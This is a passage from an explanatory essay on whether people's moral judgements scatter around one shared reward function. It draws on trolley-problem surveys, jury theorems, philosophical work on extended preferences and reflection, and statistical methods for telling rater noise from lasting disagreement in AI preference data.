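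The Nicaraguan villagers also mentioned consequences that the scenarios left out. One said burying five people would be a lot of work for the community, and another worried about the children the five men would leave behind. These villagers may weigh individual lives much as other people do and still be more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, because they see more at stake in the five deaths.

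Groups may also differ in which features of an act they notice. Hauser reports that among about 80 autistic people who took the web test, 40 percent approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, and answers to loop track and man-in-front did not differ detectably. He suggests that autistic people have difficulty distinguishing intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. If so, they would score the acts differently even if they shared other people's weights. But with so small a sample, the comparison had only a 41 percent chance of detecting the usual difference between the two cases.

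### Averages and individuals

A country's averages can follow the common order even if most of its people don't distinguish between the cases. The figures of 81, 72 and 51 percent would result if 51 percent of people approved of all three sacrifices, 21 percent rejected only footbridge, 9 percent approved only of switch and 19 percent rejected everything. Then 70 percent of people would judge all three cases the same way. Each participant judged all three cases, and Awad and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can count how many individuals follow the order.

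Martin makes a similar calculation for Mikhail's four cases. Under the theory, throwing the switch is permissible in the switch and man-in-front cases, and acting is forbidden in the other two. Martin estimates that only about 14 percent of people would give all four predicted answers. The estimate assumes that anyone who accepts a more widely rejected sacrifice also accepts the less widely rejected ones. Without that assumption, the share could be as high as 52 percent, the proportion who gave the predicted answer in loop track.

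Hauser and colleagues have direct evidence on loop track and man-in-front, the pair of cases that best isolates the principle of double effect. Of the people who judged both in one session, only 5.8 percent gave different answers. The researchers think the nearly identical wording led people to repeat their first answer, so they contacted people who had seen only one of the two cases and asked about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33 percent gave the pair of answers the principle predicts.

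However, they had invited only people whose first answer agreed with the principle. The others couldn't have given the predicted pair of answers, so the share in the whole population must be lower. If half the original participants saw each case first, about 58 percent of them would have been eligible. A third of those, or about 19 percent of the original participants, would have given the predicted pair.

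This matters for Noothigattu and colleagues' claim that Mikhail's work has validated the theory of moral grammar. Mikhail makes the simplifying assumption that the majority's answer to each case reflects the rules people have in mind. In the loop track case, 52 percent of his participants called throwing the switch impermissible, as the theory predicts. But 56 percent called it permissible in the study Mikhail co-authored with Hauser and colleagues, and 72 percent were willing to do it in the 42-country survey. Under Mikhail's assumption, these larger studies point to the opposite rule.

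Martin argues that a linguist whose informants split 52 to 48 over a sentence would stop using it as a test rather than side with the majority. The comparison seems fair, since ordinary slips don't explain why about half or more of people would approve of something their own rules forbid.

The experiments support a more modest theory that people's judgements respond to the difference between using a death as a means and merely foreseeing it, and that people often can't explain why. Hauser and colleagues asked participants who approved of throwing the switch but not of pushing the man to justify the difference. They excluded answers that were blank or added facts to the story, and accepted any other answer that based the judgement on a factual difference between the cases. Of the 330 remaining answers, 70 percent did not meet this standard. The success rate was 41 percent among people who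 had read moral philosophy and 27 percent among the others.

Unconscious rules would explain that, but unconscious weights would explain it equally well, so "validated" is too strong. The divided answers are also easier to reconcile with the like-minded model than with the grammar Noothigattu and colleagues used to defend it. In the model, people weigh the same considerations differently, so a close case should divide them.

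### One peak or several camps

But divided answers don't show that people's weights have a single peak. In the earlier society, where people subtract a penalty b for using a person as a means and b follows a bell curve around 5, about 31 percent approve of throwing the switch in loop track to save five. Two camps would produce the same figure if 31 percent of people had a penalty close to 1 and 69 percent had a penalty close to 50. Most people in the first society have penalties near the average of 5, on either side of the cutoff for approving, whereas nobody in the second has a penalty near the average of about 35.

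Researchers could tell the two societies apart by varying how many people the switch would save. If it saved ten, about 98 percent of the first society would approve, but still only 31 percent of the second. Approval in the second society would stay flat until the number saved reached about 50, and then rise steeply. A plot of approval against the number saved would show one steep rise for each peak, provided that people answer consistently and don't apply an absolute rule. The published comparisons in the table can't show this because they all set five lives against one.

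Some of the variation within a country may also be temporary. Among the 47 villagers whom Winking and Koster interviewed in both rounds of their first study, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5 to 27.7 percent between rounds. Anyone who interviewed these villagers only once would have mistaken some of them for consistent opponents of sacrifice.

Even a clear single peak in trolley judgements would be evidence about only one trade-off. Judgements in a town could have one peak for how much people object to using someone as a means, and two for whether a robot should report a patient's walks to her family.

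### Other moral questions

Hauser and colleagues used artificial dilemmas, which make it easier to isolate a psychological process. Researchers can change one detail at a time, and participants have no personal attachment to an anonymous man on a railway track and no reason to favour him as a member of their own group. But these features also remove some of the main sources of moral disagreement. The researchers avoided subjects such as abortion, euthanasia and war, and acknowledge that their dilemmas explore only a fragment of moral psychology.

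The wider research Awad and colleagues summarize suggests that people in different cultures often recognize the same considerations but treat them differently. Most people think harming someone on purpose is worse than doing it by accident, but how much worse varies between cultures, and some small-scale societies treat the two alike. Every culture prohibits some kinds of killing, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation and which crimes deserve execution. In economic games, most people don't act purely out of self-interest, but their expectations of fair behaviour differ between cultures.

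A learning system could use shared considerations as its features, but it would still need a weight for each one. Even if every society agreed that a patient's wishes and her protection both count in favour of a plan, that wouldn't settle which of its three plans the care robot should carry out.

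## Other reasons to posit one underlying function

People could lack a common moral grammar and still have reward functions that scatter around one centre. Philosophers and economists have suggested at least four other things that the centre could be:

| Underlying function | Noise | Evidence against it | How to combine people's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moral truth | Mistaken beliefs about what matters | Disagreement that nobody can trace to error or bias | Estimate the truth, giving better judges more weight |
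| A psychology that everyone shares | Differences in upbringing, age and circumstances | People with the same history who want different things | Work out how these causes shape what people want |
| What people would value after reflection | Ignorance, haste and confusion | Reflection that leads people to different values | Extrapolate each person's values and act where they agree |
| The average of people's weights | Any distance from the average | None, since any population has an average | Estimate the average and the spread |

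### A moral truth

Suppose there is a fact about how much a patient's wishes matter relative to her protection, and people's weights express their beliefs about it. If the true weights are (1, 1), the daughter is mistaken when she counts protection double. This explanation fits the like-minded model better than grammatical slips do, because someone can hold a mistaken belief for years and act on it consistently. Alamdari and colleagues compare the model to research that treats votes as noisy estimates of a true ranking.

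That research goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters, n, who choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

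Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

The probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, we should expect about 61 correct votes, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer votes are correct, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number. The majority is therefore right about 98 percent of the time. A majority of 1,001 such voters would be wrong less than once in a billion decisions.

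But real voters rarely make independent errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even a secret ballot doesn't make errors independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and a language, any of which can mislead all of them at once. Suppose everyone in a town had the same schooling, which helps them on three quarters of questions, where each voter is right 70 percent of the time, and misleads them on the rest, where each is right only 30 percent of the time. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). A majority of 101 voters, however, is almost always right when the schooling helps and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it is right about 75 percent of the time, and a million voters would do no better. The correlation between any two voters is only 0.125, so a researcher could easily overlook the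 cause.

Weights have a similar limit. If each person's deviation on a feature has variance σ², and any two people's deviations have correlation ρ, the average deviation of n people has variance

σ²(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

As n grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million people's weights is no more accurate than averaging the weights of ten independent people.

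Correlations do less harm if they are local. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the correct answer in a large population, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small. The average could become small if people copied only their neighbours, because most pairs of people in a large country aren't neighbours. It wouldn't if everyone had the same misleading schooling.

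Taking everything the voters share as fixed may well make their remaining errors independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this usually fails to solve the problem. On questions where the shared influences mislead people, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Voting as estimation

*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) develops Condorcet's idea into a statistical method. Suppose 55 of 100 voters choose option A and 45 choose option B, and each voter is right 60 percent of the time. Because A leads by ten votes, this result is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if A is correct as it is if B is correct.

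With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Young illustrates this with 60 voters judging which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar. They prefer more police to longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences to training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training to more police by 35 to 25. For each possible ranking, Young counts the votes that agree with it, pair by pair. Ranking sentences first, training second and police third gives 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, the highest total. Ranking police first, sentences second and training third gives 33 + 42 + 25 = 100. If voters all have the same better-than-even chance of ordering any pair correctly, and all their judgements are independent, the ranking with the highest total is the most likely to be true.

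The option at the top of that ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Jean-Charles de Borda's method is sometimes better at identifying the best option. Borda's method gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. In the care-home society, both methods choose the balanced plan, which wins both of its pairwise votes.

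If some voters judge better than others, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A nurse who is right 90 percent of the time would have about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60 percent of the time, so she could outvote five such people. The like-minded model doesn't allow for such differences. Setting the weights also requires a track record, which Young illustrates with the board of a central bank, whose members' views on interest rates can be checked against later inflation. Judgments about how much the patient's wishes matter can't be checked against any later event.

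Young contrasts this "rationalist" view of voting with a "relativist" one, in which people disagree because their values differ, and voting should find a fair compromise. The same rule can serve both views, because the ranking most likely to be true also has the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters, which makes it a natural compromise. So the fact that a rule works well is not evidence that the votes are estimates of a true ranking.

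Jury theorems also need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on who votes or how the votes are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this standard needn't be independent of all human opinion. It could be a moral standard that a society had constructed before the vote. But the average of the voters' own weights doesn't qualify, because it changes with the choice of voters, so anyone who defines w* as the centre of people's values can't use Condorcet's theorem to defend it.

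### Disagreement that error may not explain

Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, have to explain why people disagree so much about them. Realists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink attribute much of the disagreement to self-interest, prejudice, poor reasoning or false beliefs about non-moral facts. If they are right, careful and well-informed people should disagree much less.

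John Doris and Alexandra Plakias doubt that such explanations always work. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), they discuss research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on attitudes to honour in the United States. In one experiment, employers received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man who had publicly humiliated him. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. Replies to an applicant who had stolen cars didn't differ by region. Northern and southern employers read the same account and had nothing obvious to gain from excusing the killing, so Doris and Plakias think some disagreement of this kind would probably survive reflection.

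A realist can reply that one region has made a subtler mistake, since people can be wrong about a fact for centuries. This reply defends the claim that there is a moral truth, but not the like-minded-agents assumption, which rules out regional differences.

### One psychology with many causes

The economist John Harsanyi proposed that once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on, we should assume that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own. He called this the similarity postulate. On this view, the patient and her daughter want different plans only because their genes and experiences differ.

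George Stigler and Gary Becker took a similar position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They recommended that economists treat tastes as stable and much the same for everyone, and explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and past experience. For example, someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of another hour of it, and so may listen more than a beginner with the same underlying tastes. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because one can always attribute a remaining difference to some unrecorded experience. It is more useful as advice to look for causes. A robot that followed this advice would learn how people's weights depend on their circumstances instead of averaging the weights.

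Harsanyi wanted a shared function so that he could compare how well off different people are. He relied on extended preferences, preferences about living in certain conditions with a certain person's character and tastes. Kenneth Arrow argued similarly that everyone should have the same utility function if we count the ability to enjoy wine as a good, alongside the wine itself. The causal argument for this conclusion is that the laws of psychology are the same for everybody, so a formula that includes every cause of people's preferences would also hold for everybody.

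Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that such a formula isn't a shared preference. In one of his examples, people care about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and the balance between them depends on their age, t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

At 30, excitement counts for more than twice as much as comfort, and at 80, comfort counts for four times as much as excitement. The formula holds for everyone, but it describes different preferences at each age. Dividing it by t/100 changes none of these preferences, because at any given age this only changes the scale. Yet it can reverse a comparison between ages. For a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, the two versions give:

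| Age | Original formula | After dividing by t/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Being 80 seems better under the original formula, and being 30 seems better under the other version. Neither version shows which age anyone prefers, because age appears in the formula only as a cause of preferences, not as something people have preferences about.

The same problem would arise for a care robot with a perfect formula for predicting people's weights from their life histories. The formula would correctly give the patient (2, 1) and her daughter (1, 2), but it wouldn't determine whose weights the robot should use. Averaging its predictions over the town would give a centre that moved whenever the mix of life histories changed, for example as the population aged.

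Describing the alternatives in more detail doesn't remove the disagreement either. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now, but he prefers the academic life because he values knowledge now. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. They would still disagree if the descriptions included the causes of each person's tastes, because both would still judge the alternatives by their present values.

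Broome also considers an argument that doesn't depend on causes. If he took on all of the adviser's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would be left, so her life would be just as good for him as it is for her. He accepts this. But for it to follow that people's preferences must agree, everyone would have to prefer whatever is better for them, and Broome doubts that they do, even when they are rational and well informed.

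Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, also reject the idea that everyone has the same extended preferences. They then reject a weaker principle, that anyone who considers living as another person, with that person's preferences, must rank the options as that person does. In the care home, this principle would require the daughter to prefer wishes-first for the case in which she was her mother and loved independence as her mother does. But the daughter might hope that someone would keep her indoors if she ever became so careless of her own safety.

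If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2017) shows that combining them leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem about the limits of voting rules. Greaves and Lederman recommend rules under which the ranking of two options can depend on how people rank other options. Young's rule has this property. In the crime example, 33 of 60 voters preferred more police to longer sentences, but the rule ranked longer sentences higher because of the votes about training.

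### Agreement after reflection

Another candidate for the underlying function is what people would value if they knew more and thought more carefully. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a powerful AI system the goal of working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and acting on those wishes where they agreed.

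The philosopher Michael Smith made such agreement part of the meaning of moral claims in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, "there is a reason to respect the patient's wishes" means that all fully rational people would want someone in that situation to respect them. If fully rational people would want different things, there are no reasons of the kind that moral claims assume.

This reason gives w* a meaning between a truth independent of people and the centre of their present values. In the earlier example, everyone in the society undervalues old people's wishes. If they would all give up this prejudice after thinking it through, the underlying weights could be (1, 1), even if there is no moral truth beyond what these people would come to think. To find these weights, the robot would need evidence of how people's judgements change, perhaps from interviews before and after a week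 of living as patients.

Smith found some grounds for optimism in past moral disputes that ended in broad agreement, such as the dispute over slavery. But people can come to agree for reasons other than good reasoning. When people deliberate, they share their sources, which makes their judgements more alike whether or not the sources are sound. Two towns that each discussed the patient's walk at length could therefore settle on different answers. One person might also reach different conclusions depending on what she heard first. If she began with the story of a patient who died after a fall, she might find later arguments for independence less convincing than if she began with the story of a patient confined to her room for years.

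Broome gives a reason to expect even people who reason perfectly to disagree. He thinks life contains different sorts of goods, and that no objective scale completely ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. An academic and a financial adviser can then weigh knowledge and luxury differently without either being irrational, ill-informed or wrong. Greaves and Lederman similarly see no reason why information and consistency would remove such differences, unless "rationality" already includes a view about which life is better. These arguments make complete convergence doubtful but don't rule it out, and nobody has been able to observe fully rational people.

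Partial convergence could still be useful. Suppose reflection would lead everyone to give both features positive weights, with neither weight more than twice the other. They would all prefer the balanced plan to the earlier plan that scored 0.8 on both features, but some would still want the wishes-first plan and others the safety-first plan. Yudkowsky suggested that stopping a system from doing something should take less agreement than making it act. A robot built on this principle could rule out the 0.8 plan but would have to leave the decision about the walk to someone else.

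### The average as a summary

The underlying function can also simply summarize the population. In economists' random-utility models, an option's value to a person is a systematic part plus a random part. The random part covers whatever the researcher hasn't observed, so it needn't involve a mistake. Hierarchical models, such as the Moral Machine model described earlier, treat people's weights as draws from a distribution around a mean. Either kind of model can help a robot predict what a new patient will want. Neither requires anyone to hold the average values or come to accept them after reflection, so a good fit doesn't show that people are aiming for the average.

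Economists have long used a similar device, a representative individual whose choices stand for those of a whole economy. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that this individual may respond to a change differently from the population, and may even prefer one option when every actual person prefers the other.

Both things can happen in a town where 45 percent of people have the patient's weights, 45 percent the daughter's and 10 percent the nurse's. The average weights are (1.45, 1.45), so a representative with these weights chooses the balanced plan, which only 10 percent of the town chooses. If the balanced plan's protection score then falls from 1 to 0.4, the representative abandons the plan, but 90 percent of the town makes the same choices as before.

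Suppose a researcher uses Max Entropy to fit one set of weights to the town's original choices. Weights of about (−3, −3) reproduce the shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent exactly. If the plan that scores 0.8 on both features then becomes available, it is worth −4.8 under these weights, while the balanced plan is worth −6. The representative therefore prefers the new plan, although everyone in the town prefers the balanced one.

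The average of people's actual weights can't go wrong in this second way. When reward is a weighted sum, a plan that everyone prefers to another also scores higher under the average weights. That is a point in favour of the average as a compromise, but other compromises are possible. Young gives an example with 41 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 21 | A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A |
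| 4 | C, A, B |
| 11 | C, B, A |

Young measures the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The median, which has the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings, is A, B, C. The mean, which has the smallest total squared distance, is B, A, C, even though more than half the voters agree on A, B, C. Squaring gives extra influence to the 11 voters whose rankings are furthest from the majority's, so he prefers the median.

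When Noothigattu and colleagues assume that deviations follow a bell curve, they don't have to choose between the mean and the median, because the two are the same. If people's weights are skewed, the mean and median can lead to different plans, and whoever builds the robot has to choose between them.

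## Telling noise from lasting disagreement

To test whether people are like-minded, researchers need to know whether people's differences from the centre last, and whether they vary by group or cluster into camps. The most common data are single answers from anonymous people, which aren't enough to establish even whether a difference lasts.

### Three towns with the same vote

Suppose a survey makes people choose between wishes-first and safety-first, and they split 50/50. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this result fits three very different towns. As in the earlier example of 62 percent support, everybody may waver in the same way, or there may be two firm camps. It may also be that nobody has a preference, and people tick a box only because the form requires it.

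They describe the answers to a question with three numbers, which they call the semantic triple:

- the lean, μ, which is the average answer when one option counts as 1 and the other as −1
- persistent disagreement, τ, the variance of people's long-run average answers
- the share of responses, α, in which the person has no preference between the options

Anonymous forced choices reveal only the lean (μ). For a given lean, the share of responses that hide a missing preference (α) can be anything from zero to 1 − |μ|, and persistent disagreement (τ) can be anything from zero to 1 − α − μ². The ambiguity is greatest when responses split 50/50, because the lean is then zero and either α or τ could be as high as 1. At 90/10 the lean is 0.8, so α is at most 0.2 and τ is at most 0.36.

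A care robot should behave differently in the three towns. Where people waver, one plan for everyone may be fine. Where they are split into two groups with firm views, the robot should probably follow each patient's own view, and where they have no preference, it should ask them something more useful. But the survey results are the same in all three towns, so for any two of them, a test that uses only these results will misidentify at least one at least half the time, however many people answer.

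This result assumes that people without a preference choose at random. If they tend to tick the first box instead, even the direction the answers lean is misleading.

Forced choices can also hide the fact that people find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt, with three participants judging each prompt. For 79 percent of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support. This is weaker evidence of a shared view than it seems, because participants accepted about 65 percent of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would produce two or more majority-supported answers for about 80 percent of prompts. The study does show that people often accept more than one answer when allowed to.

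### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can measure lasting disagreement by asking some people the same question twice. If answers are coded as 1 and −1, the product of two answers is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − average product) / 2.

For two people chosen at random, the average product is μ², because their answers are independent. For one person who answers twice and whose long-run average is m, it is m². Averaged over everybody, m² equals μ² + τ, since a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. So

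P(two people differ) = (1 − μ²)/2

P(one person's two answers differ) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(two people differ) − P(one person's two answers differ) = τ/2

Suppose two people disagree 30 percent of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 10 percent of the time. Persistent disagreement is twice the gap between these rates, or 0.4. If people never changed their answers but still disagreed with each other 30 percent of the time, it would be 0.6. Two thirds of the variation in answers is therefore lasting, and the other third comes from individuals' inconsistency.

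Repeats don't distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, since both groups give inconsistent answers. A "neither" option does:

| Town | Forced choice | One person's two answers differ | Choose "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody wavers | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues tested these ideas only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. They simulated questions on which a system should ignore disagreement as noise, adapt to each person, or ask for more information. A rule that used only single forced choices did little better than guessing, while one that also used repeats and a "neither" option reliably chose the right response. The simulations had 512 single answers per question and at most 64 each of the repeats and the answers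 with a "neither" option. The mathematical guarantee requires far more data, about 61,000 single answers and 15,000 repeated pairs for 95 percent confidence on one question whose values lie at least 0.1 from the cutoffs between the three responses.

The formula also assumes that someone's second answer doesn't depend on the first, but people may repeat their first answer, as Hauser and colleagues suspected their participants did. In the example above, if half the participants remembered their first answer and copied it, only 5 percent of repeated answers would differ. The formula would then give a persistent disagreement of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

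Waiting longer between the two questions reduces this problem, but gives people time to change their minds. A patient who chooses safety-first in January and wishes-first in June may have thought carefully in between. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning and ignore changes due to lapses of attention or cognitive biases. In the study, more than 400 people chose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions. Having more than two sessions helps distinguish a change of mind from noise, because someone who has changed their mind should stick to the new answer, while someone who wavers may well go back to the old one.

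### How often people change their answers

Psychologists have measured such changes for dilemmas like the trolley problem. In one study, 288 people, nearly all of them British, read six dilemmas and rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They rated the dilemmas again about a week later, with the characters' names changed so that participants would be less likely to remember their answers. About half of the ratings changed. In 14 percent of cases, the person moved from one side of the scale to the other, for example from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it.

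The average correlation between a dilemma's ratings in the two rounds was 0.66. If people's wavering is random and equally strong in both rounds, this means about two thirds of the variation between people is lasting. Pooled learning therefore wrongly treats most of this variation as noise, and the like-minded model gets the rest wrong because it leaves out wavering.

The participants don't seem to have changed their minds for good reasons. A third round a week later included 241 of them. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16 percent said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changes.

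The people who rate answers for AI developers are also inconsistent, though it is harder to say by how much. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed the harm ratings mentioned earlier, which come from the PluriHarms dataset and run from 0 to 100. They paired ratings that the same person had given to similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 36 percent of 673 pairs were inconsistent.

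That figure overstates the inconsistency, because the ratings came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29 percent of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another. Even these prompts differed in wording, so the differences reflect people's sensitivity to phrasing as well as their inconsistency.

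PRISM, the other dataset in the analysis, does contain exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real attitude to the content, such as a routine greeting. In 14 more, people seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot, for example about whether a chatbot's neutral reply to a controversial question was balanced or evasive. Because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent, these counts don't measure how common inconsistency is.

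Removing inconsistent people from a dataset can also remove real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one answer in 75 percent of contexts may have a genuine but weak preference for it. They also found that people's demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers can't use these characteristics to identify unreliable raters in advance.

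### Splitting the lasting part

Even perfect repeat data can't show that people are like-minded, because the like-minded model itself includes lasting personal deviations. In the care-home society, where 61 percent prefer the balanced plan to wishes-first and nobody wavers, persistent disagreement on this question is about 0.95. It would be the same in a town with two firm camps of 61 and 39 percent. Persistent disagreement also includes stable differences in interpretation, like those over the word "helpful".

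If researchers know which groups people belong to, they can extend the repeat formula. Two members of the same group disagree less often than two people chosen at random if the groups differ. Doubling that gap gives the variance between the groups' average answers, by the same algebra as before. Suppose the figures for a question are:

| Comparison | Answers differ |
|---|---|
| Two people chosen at random | 30% |
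| Two people from the same region | 28% |
| One person asked twice | 10% |

The group-linked part of persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.04, and the personal part is 2 × (0.28 − 0.10) = 0.36. If people are like-minded, the group-linked part should be zero for regions, generations and any other groups that people didn't join because of their values.

Party membership is a less clear test because, in a like-minded society, people who happen to care a lot about independence might all join the same party. Membership would then predict their weights without having caused them.

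### Looking for hidden groups

Sometimes researchers don't know the relevant groups. Cultural consensus analysis, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), looks for signs of them in the pattern of agreement between people. The method came from anthropology, where researchers may want to know what a community believes, such as which illnesses are contagious, without having the correct answers to check people's responses against.

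The model assumes that the community has one answer key. Person i knows any given answer with probability D_i, their competence, and otherwise guesses. On a yes-or-no question, two people certainly agree if both know the answer, and agree half the time if at least one of them guesses. So

P(i and j agree) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/2

and therefore

2 × P(i and j agree) − 1 = D_i D_j

Two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should agree on 70 percent of questions, which gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, the product of their competences. If there is one answer key, a single number per person explains the whole table of agreement between pairs. Researchers check this by computing the table's eigenvalues, each of which measures how much of the pattern one independent factor explains. By the usual rule of thumb, there is one answer key if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the second and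 nobody's estimated competence is negative.

This rule can miss real camps. Suppose a town has two equally large camps whose members are all equally competent, and the camps have the same answers to 80 percent of the questions and opposite answers to the rest. Apart from chance variation, the largest eigenvalue is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the second. The town passes the test even though it is evenly split on a fifth of the questions. Those could be the questions the care robot needs answered.

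The test can also reject a like-minded society. Suppose the care-home society's members compare many pairs of plans, with every combination of gains and losses on the two features equally likely. The largest eigenvalue is then only about 2.1 times the second largest. People who give extra weight to wishes do so on every question that involves wishes, so they agree with each other more often than the model predicts. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the ratio would be above 5 and the society would pass. The test is therefore better at showing how strongly one common view dominates people's answers than at showing whether their deviations come from a single source.

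A more direct approach is to fit one model with a single centre and others with several, then see which best predicts answers the researchers held back. They need held-back answers because extra centres nearly always improve the fit to the answers used to fit the models.

But a better fit with two centres needn't mean there are two groups. If people's weights have a single peak with a long tail on one side, two bell curves may describe them better than one. Two groups can also look like one. Suppose half the town has weights scattered around the patient's (2, 1) and half around her daughter's (1, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 on each feature. Two equally large bell curves merge into one peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. These centres are about 1.4 apart, so the town's weights have a single peak, at (1.5, 1.5).

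The kind of answer people give also limits what a model can learn. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that when people's preferences differ in ways researchers can't observe, comparisons between two options are not enough to identify those preferences, but rankings of three or more can be. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the problem as one in which subgroups' preferences mix in the data and can't be separated without further structure.

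In the simplest case, each person compares only one pair of plans. Suppose half the town has the patient's ranking (wishes-first, balanced, safety-first) and half has her daughter's (safety-first, balanced, wishes-first). Every pair of plans then splits the town 50/50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Asking everyone to rank all three plans would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first town would put the balanced plan first or last.

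Anonymous comparisons may not even reveal the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that learning it from such data is impossible when people's preferences differ. Suppose half of the people value plan A at 10 points more than plan B, and the other half value B at 1 point more than A. On average, A is worth 4.5 points more. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose A about 63 percent of the time. They would choose A equally often if everyone valued it at 0.55 points more than B. A researcher who fits one reward function to the answers would find this smaller gap and have no sign that it was wrong.

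### Keeping disagreement while removing error

When the groups are known, researchers can try to remove people's errors while keeping the differences between groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method for doing this with data from annotators, the people who label examples for AI systems to learn from. The method resembles cultural consensus analysis but has a separate answer key for each group. It assumes that each annotator has some probability of giving their group's answer to an item, and otherwise labels it according to personal habit. It estimates the answer keys and the annotators' reliability together.

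Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the correct answers. They divided 150 annotators into a majority of 80 percent and a minority of 20 percent, and gave each of 500 items five labels. Methods that assume one correct answer per item recovered the majority's answers well, but recovered fewer of the minority's as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the most similar single-answer method, which tends to misclassify members of the minority as careless workers.

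Learning a small group's answers takes much more data. When the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, five labels per item were enough to reach 92 percent accuracy on the minority's answers. When it made up 10 percent, even 15 labels per item gave lower accuracy. With five labels per item and a minority of 10 percent, about 59 percent of items have no label from the minority.

The simulations also give a reason not to treat NUTMEG's output as a test of whether groups differ. When the groups rarely disagreed, the method overestimated how often they did, and the overestimate grew as annotators made more errors. Researchers could check for this by randomly shuffling the group labels and measuring how much disagreement the method still reports.

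Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, AI models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted new annotators' answers better than models trained on other labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference, and the researchers infer that opinions didn't vary systematically between these groups. Yet most of the examples were highly subjective. One person might object to an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word, while another might excuse an unkind one as sarcasm. Group membership doesn't explain such disagreement, which we would expect among like-minded people, but also among people divided into camps that cut across gender, age, race and education.

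NUTMEG can't tell these possibilities apart, because it treats every departure from the group's answer as an error. If the patient chooses wishes-first every time but her group mostly favours safety-first, the method will rate her as unreliable, just as it would someone who answered at random. Asking both of them the same questions again would reveal the difference, because only she would answer consistently.

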